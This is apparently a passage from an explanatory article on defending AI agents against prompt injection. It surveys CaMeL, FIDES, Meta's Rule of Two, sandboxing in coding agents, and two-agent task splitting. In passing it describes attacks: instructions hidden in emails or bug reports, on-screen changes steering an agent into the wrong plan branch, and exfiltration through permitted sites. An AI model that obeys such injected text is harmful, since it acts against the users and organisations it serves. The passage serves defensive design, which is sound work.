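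The design works best when the request determines the steps. It struggles with a request such as "do what this email asks", because the planner can't know the steps without reading the email. It has similar trouble with fixing a bug, because the developer's agent has to read the bug report and some of the code before deciding which file to change. AgentDojo doesn't test this kind of work, so CaMeL's 77% is weak evidence of how well it would suit a coding agent.

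### Later designs and their costs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that relaxes the requirement to plan everything in advance by letting the planner choose each step as results arrive. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. The planner can keep an untrusted result hidden in a variable and pass it to another tool without reading it. If the planner does read the result, FIDES treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted too and can block sensitive tool calls. This suits a wider range of tasks, but many of them require the agent to read untrusted text, and it loses some of its permissions when it does.

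*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes several simpler designs based on the same principle, that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In the strictest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This makes injection through the results impossible, but a coding agent built this way could not read error messages.

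In 2026, Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Planning ahead is harder for these agents because the next click depends on what appears on the screen. Their planner writes a complete plan with alternative branches before the agent looks at anything. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps, but could change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The design therefore needs further checks on the branches, and it reduced task completion much more than CaMeL did on AgentDojo.

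Agents that run code still need a sandbox when they use these designs. If a CaMeL plan includes the step "run the tests", the interpreter can check whether that step is allowed, but it doesn't control what the tests do once they start, so a sandbox has to limit them. An agent that also sends messages needs both protections, because a sandbox can't detect that an allowed email has the wrong recipient.

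### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a much simpler test in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which developers can apply without building a new kind of agent. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes input that an attacker may have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

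If a task needs all three, Meta says a person should supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions. Meta presents the rule as a precaution while nobody can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

A coding agent that reads strangers' bug reports on a developer's laptop, with saved passwords and an open network connection, has all three. On a disposable machine without credentials or private code, it can still read the reports and change files, but it has nothing sensitive to reach. The developer could instead let it use internal systems and make changes, but give it only text from trusted colleagues. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent restricted in this second way.

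The rule helps find the most dangerous combinations, but an agent that follows it can still cause harm. For example, an agent with no access to private data could delete its project or send spam. Separate sessions can also influence each other through files such as AGENTS.md, so the developer must treat these files as untrusted input or delete them between sessions.

Human approval is the weakest part of the rule, since people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them.

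### Whether strict isolation makes agents useless

An agent that can't read outside files, use the network or log in to anything is easy to contain but can't do much of a programmer's work. It can't install a missing package, test a program against a shared database or submit its changes for review. Even moderate limits stop some programs from working. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect through its proxy even to a permitted server. A developer who hits such a failure may well give the tool full access or turn off the sandbox.

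The objection is much weaker for routine work, such as editing code and running tests in the project folder. There, isolation can make an agent more useful because the agent doesn't have to ask permission for every command. Anthropic gives this as a reason for Claude Code's sandbox, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same argument for Codex. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. This figure comes from the product's maker and measures interruptions, not security or completed tasks.

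According to *Running Codex safely*, OpenAI places moderate limits on Codex when its own programmers use it. Codex must work inside the sandbox. OpenAI permits expected destinations, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. This gives up some protection, since an attacker may find a way to send data through a permitted site. But Codex can complete common tasks without unrestricted network access, and approval requests are rare enough that people might read them.

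A network limit like this is easy to maintain when a project's needs are predictable. A team can permit its package registry and its own test server once, then leave the list alone. Open-ended research is harder because the team can't list in advance every website the agent will need. That work is better done on a disposable machine with broad network access and nothing private on it.

The objection remains strong when a single task requires reading text that may be hostile, access to sensitive data and the power to act. Suppose a customer reports a fault that appears only in the company's live database. An agent may need to see the database to find the fault, but it might then follow an instruction in the customer's report. The team can divide the work between two agents, as projects can divide a build pipeline into a job that reads and a job that acts. The first agent reads the report on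 an isolated machine and fills in a short form with the affected feature and the time of the fault. A program checks that both entries have the expected format. The second agent, which never sees the customer's text, uses the entries to search a copy of the database with personal data removed.

This takes longer to set up than giving one agent access to everything, and the form will leave out some details of the report. The team may decide it isn't worth the effort for a small fault in an unimportant program. But if an agent can change customer records or publish software, a few hours of setup is much less work than recovering from one successful attack.
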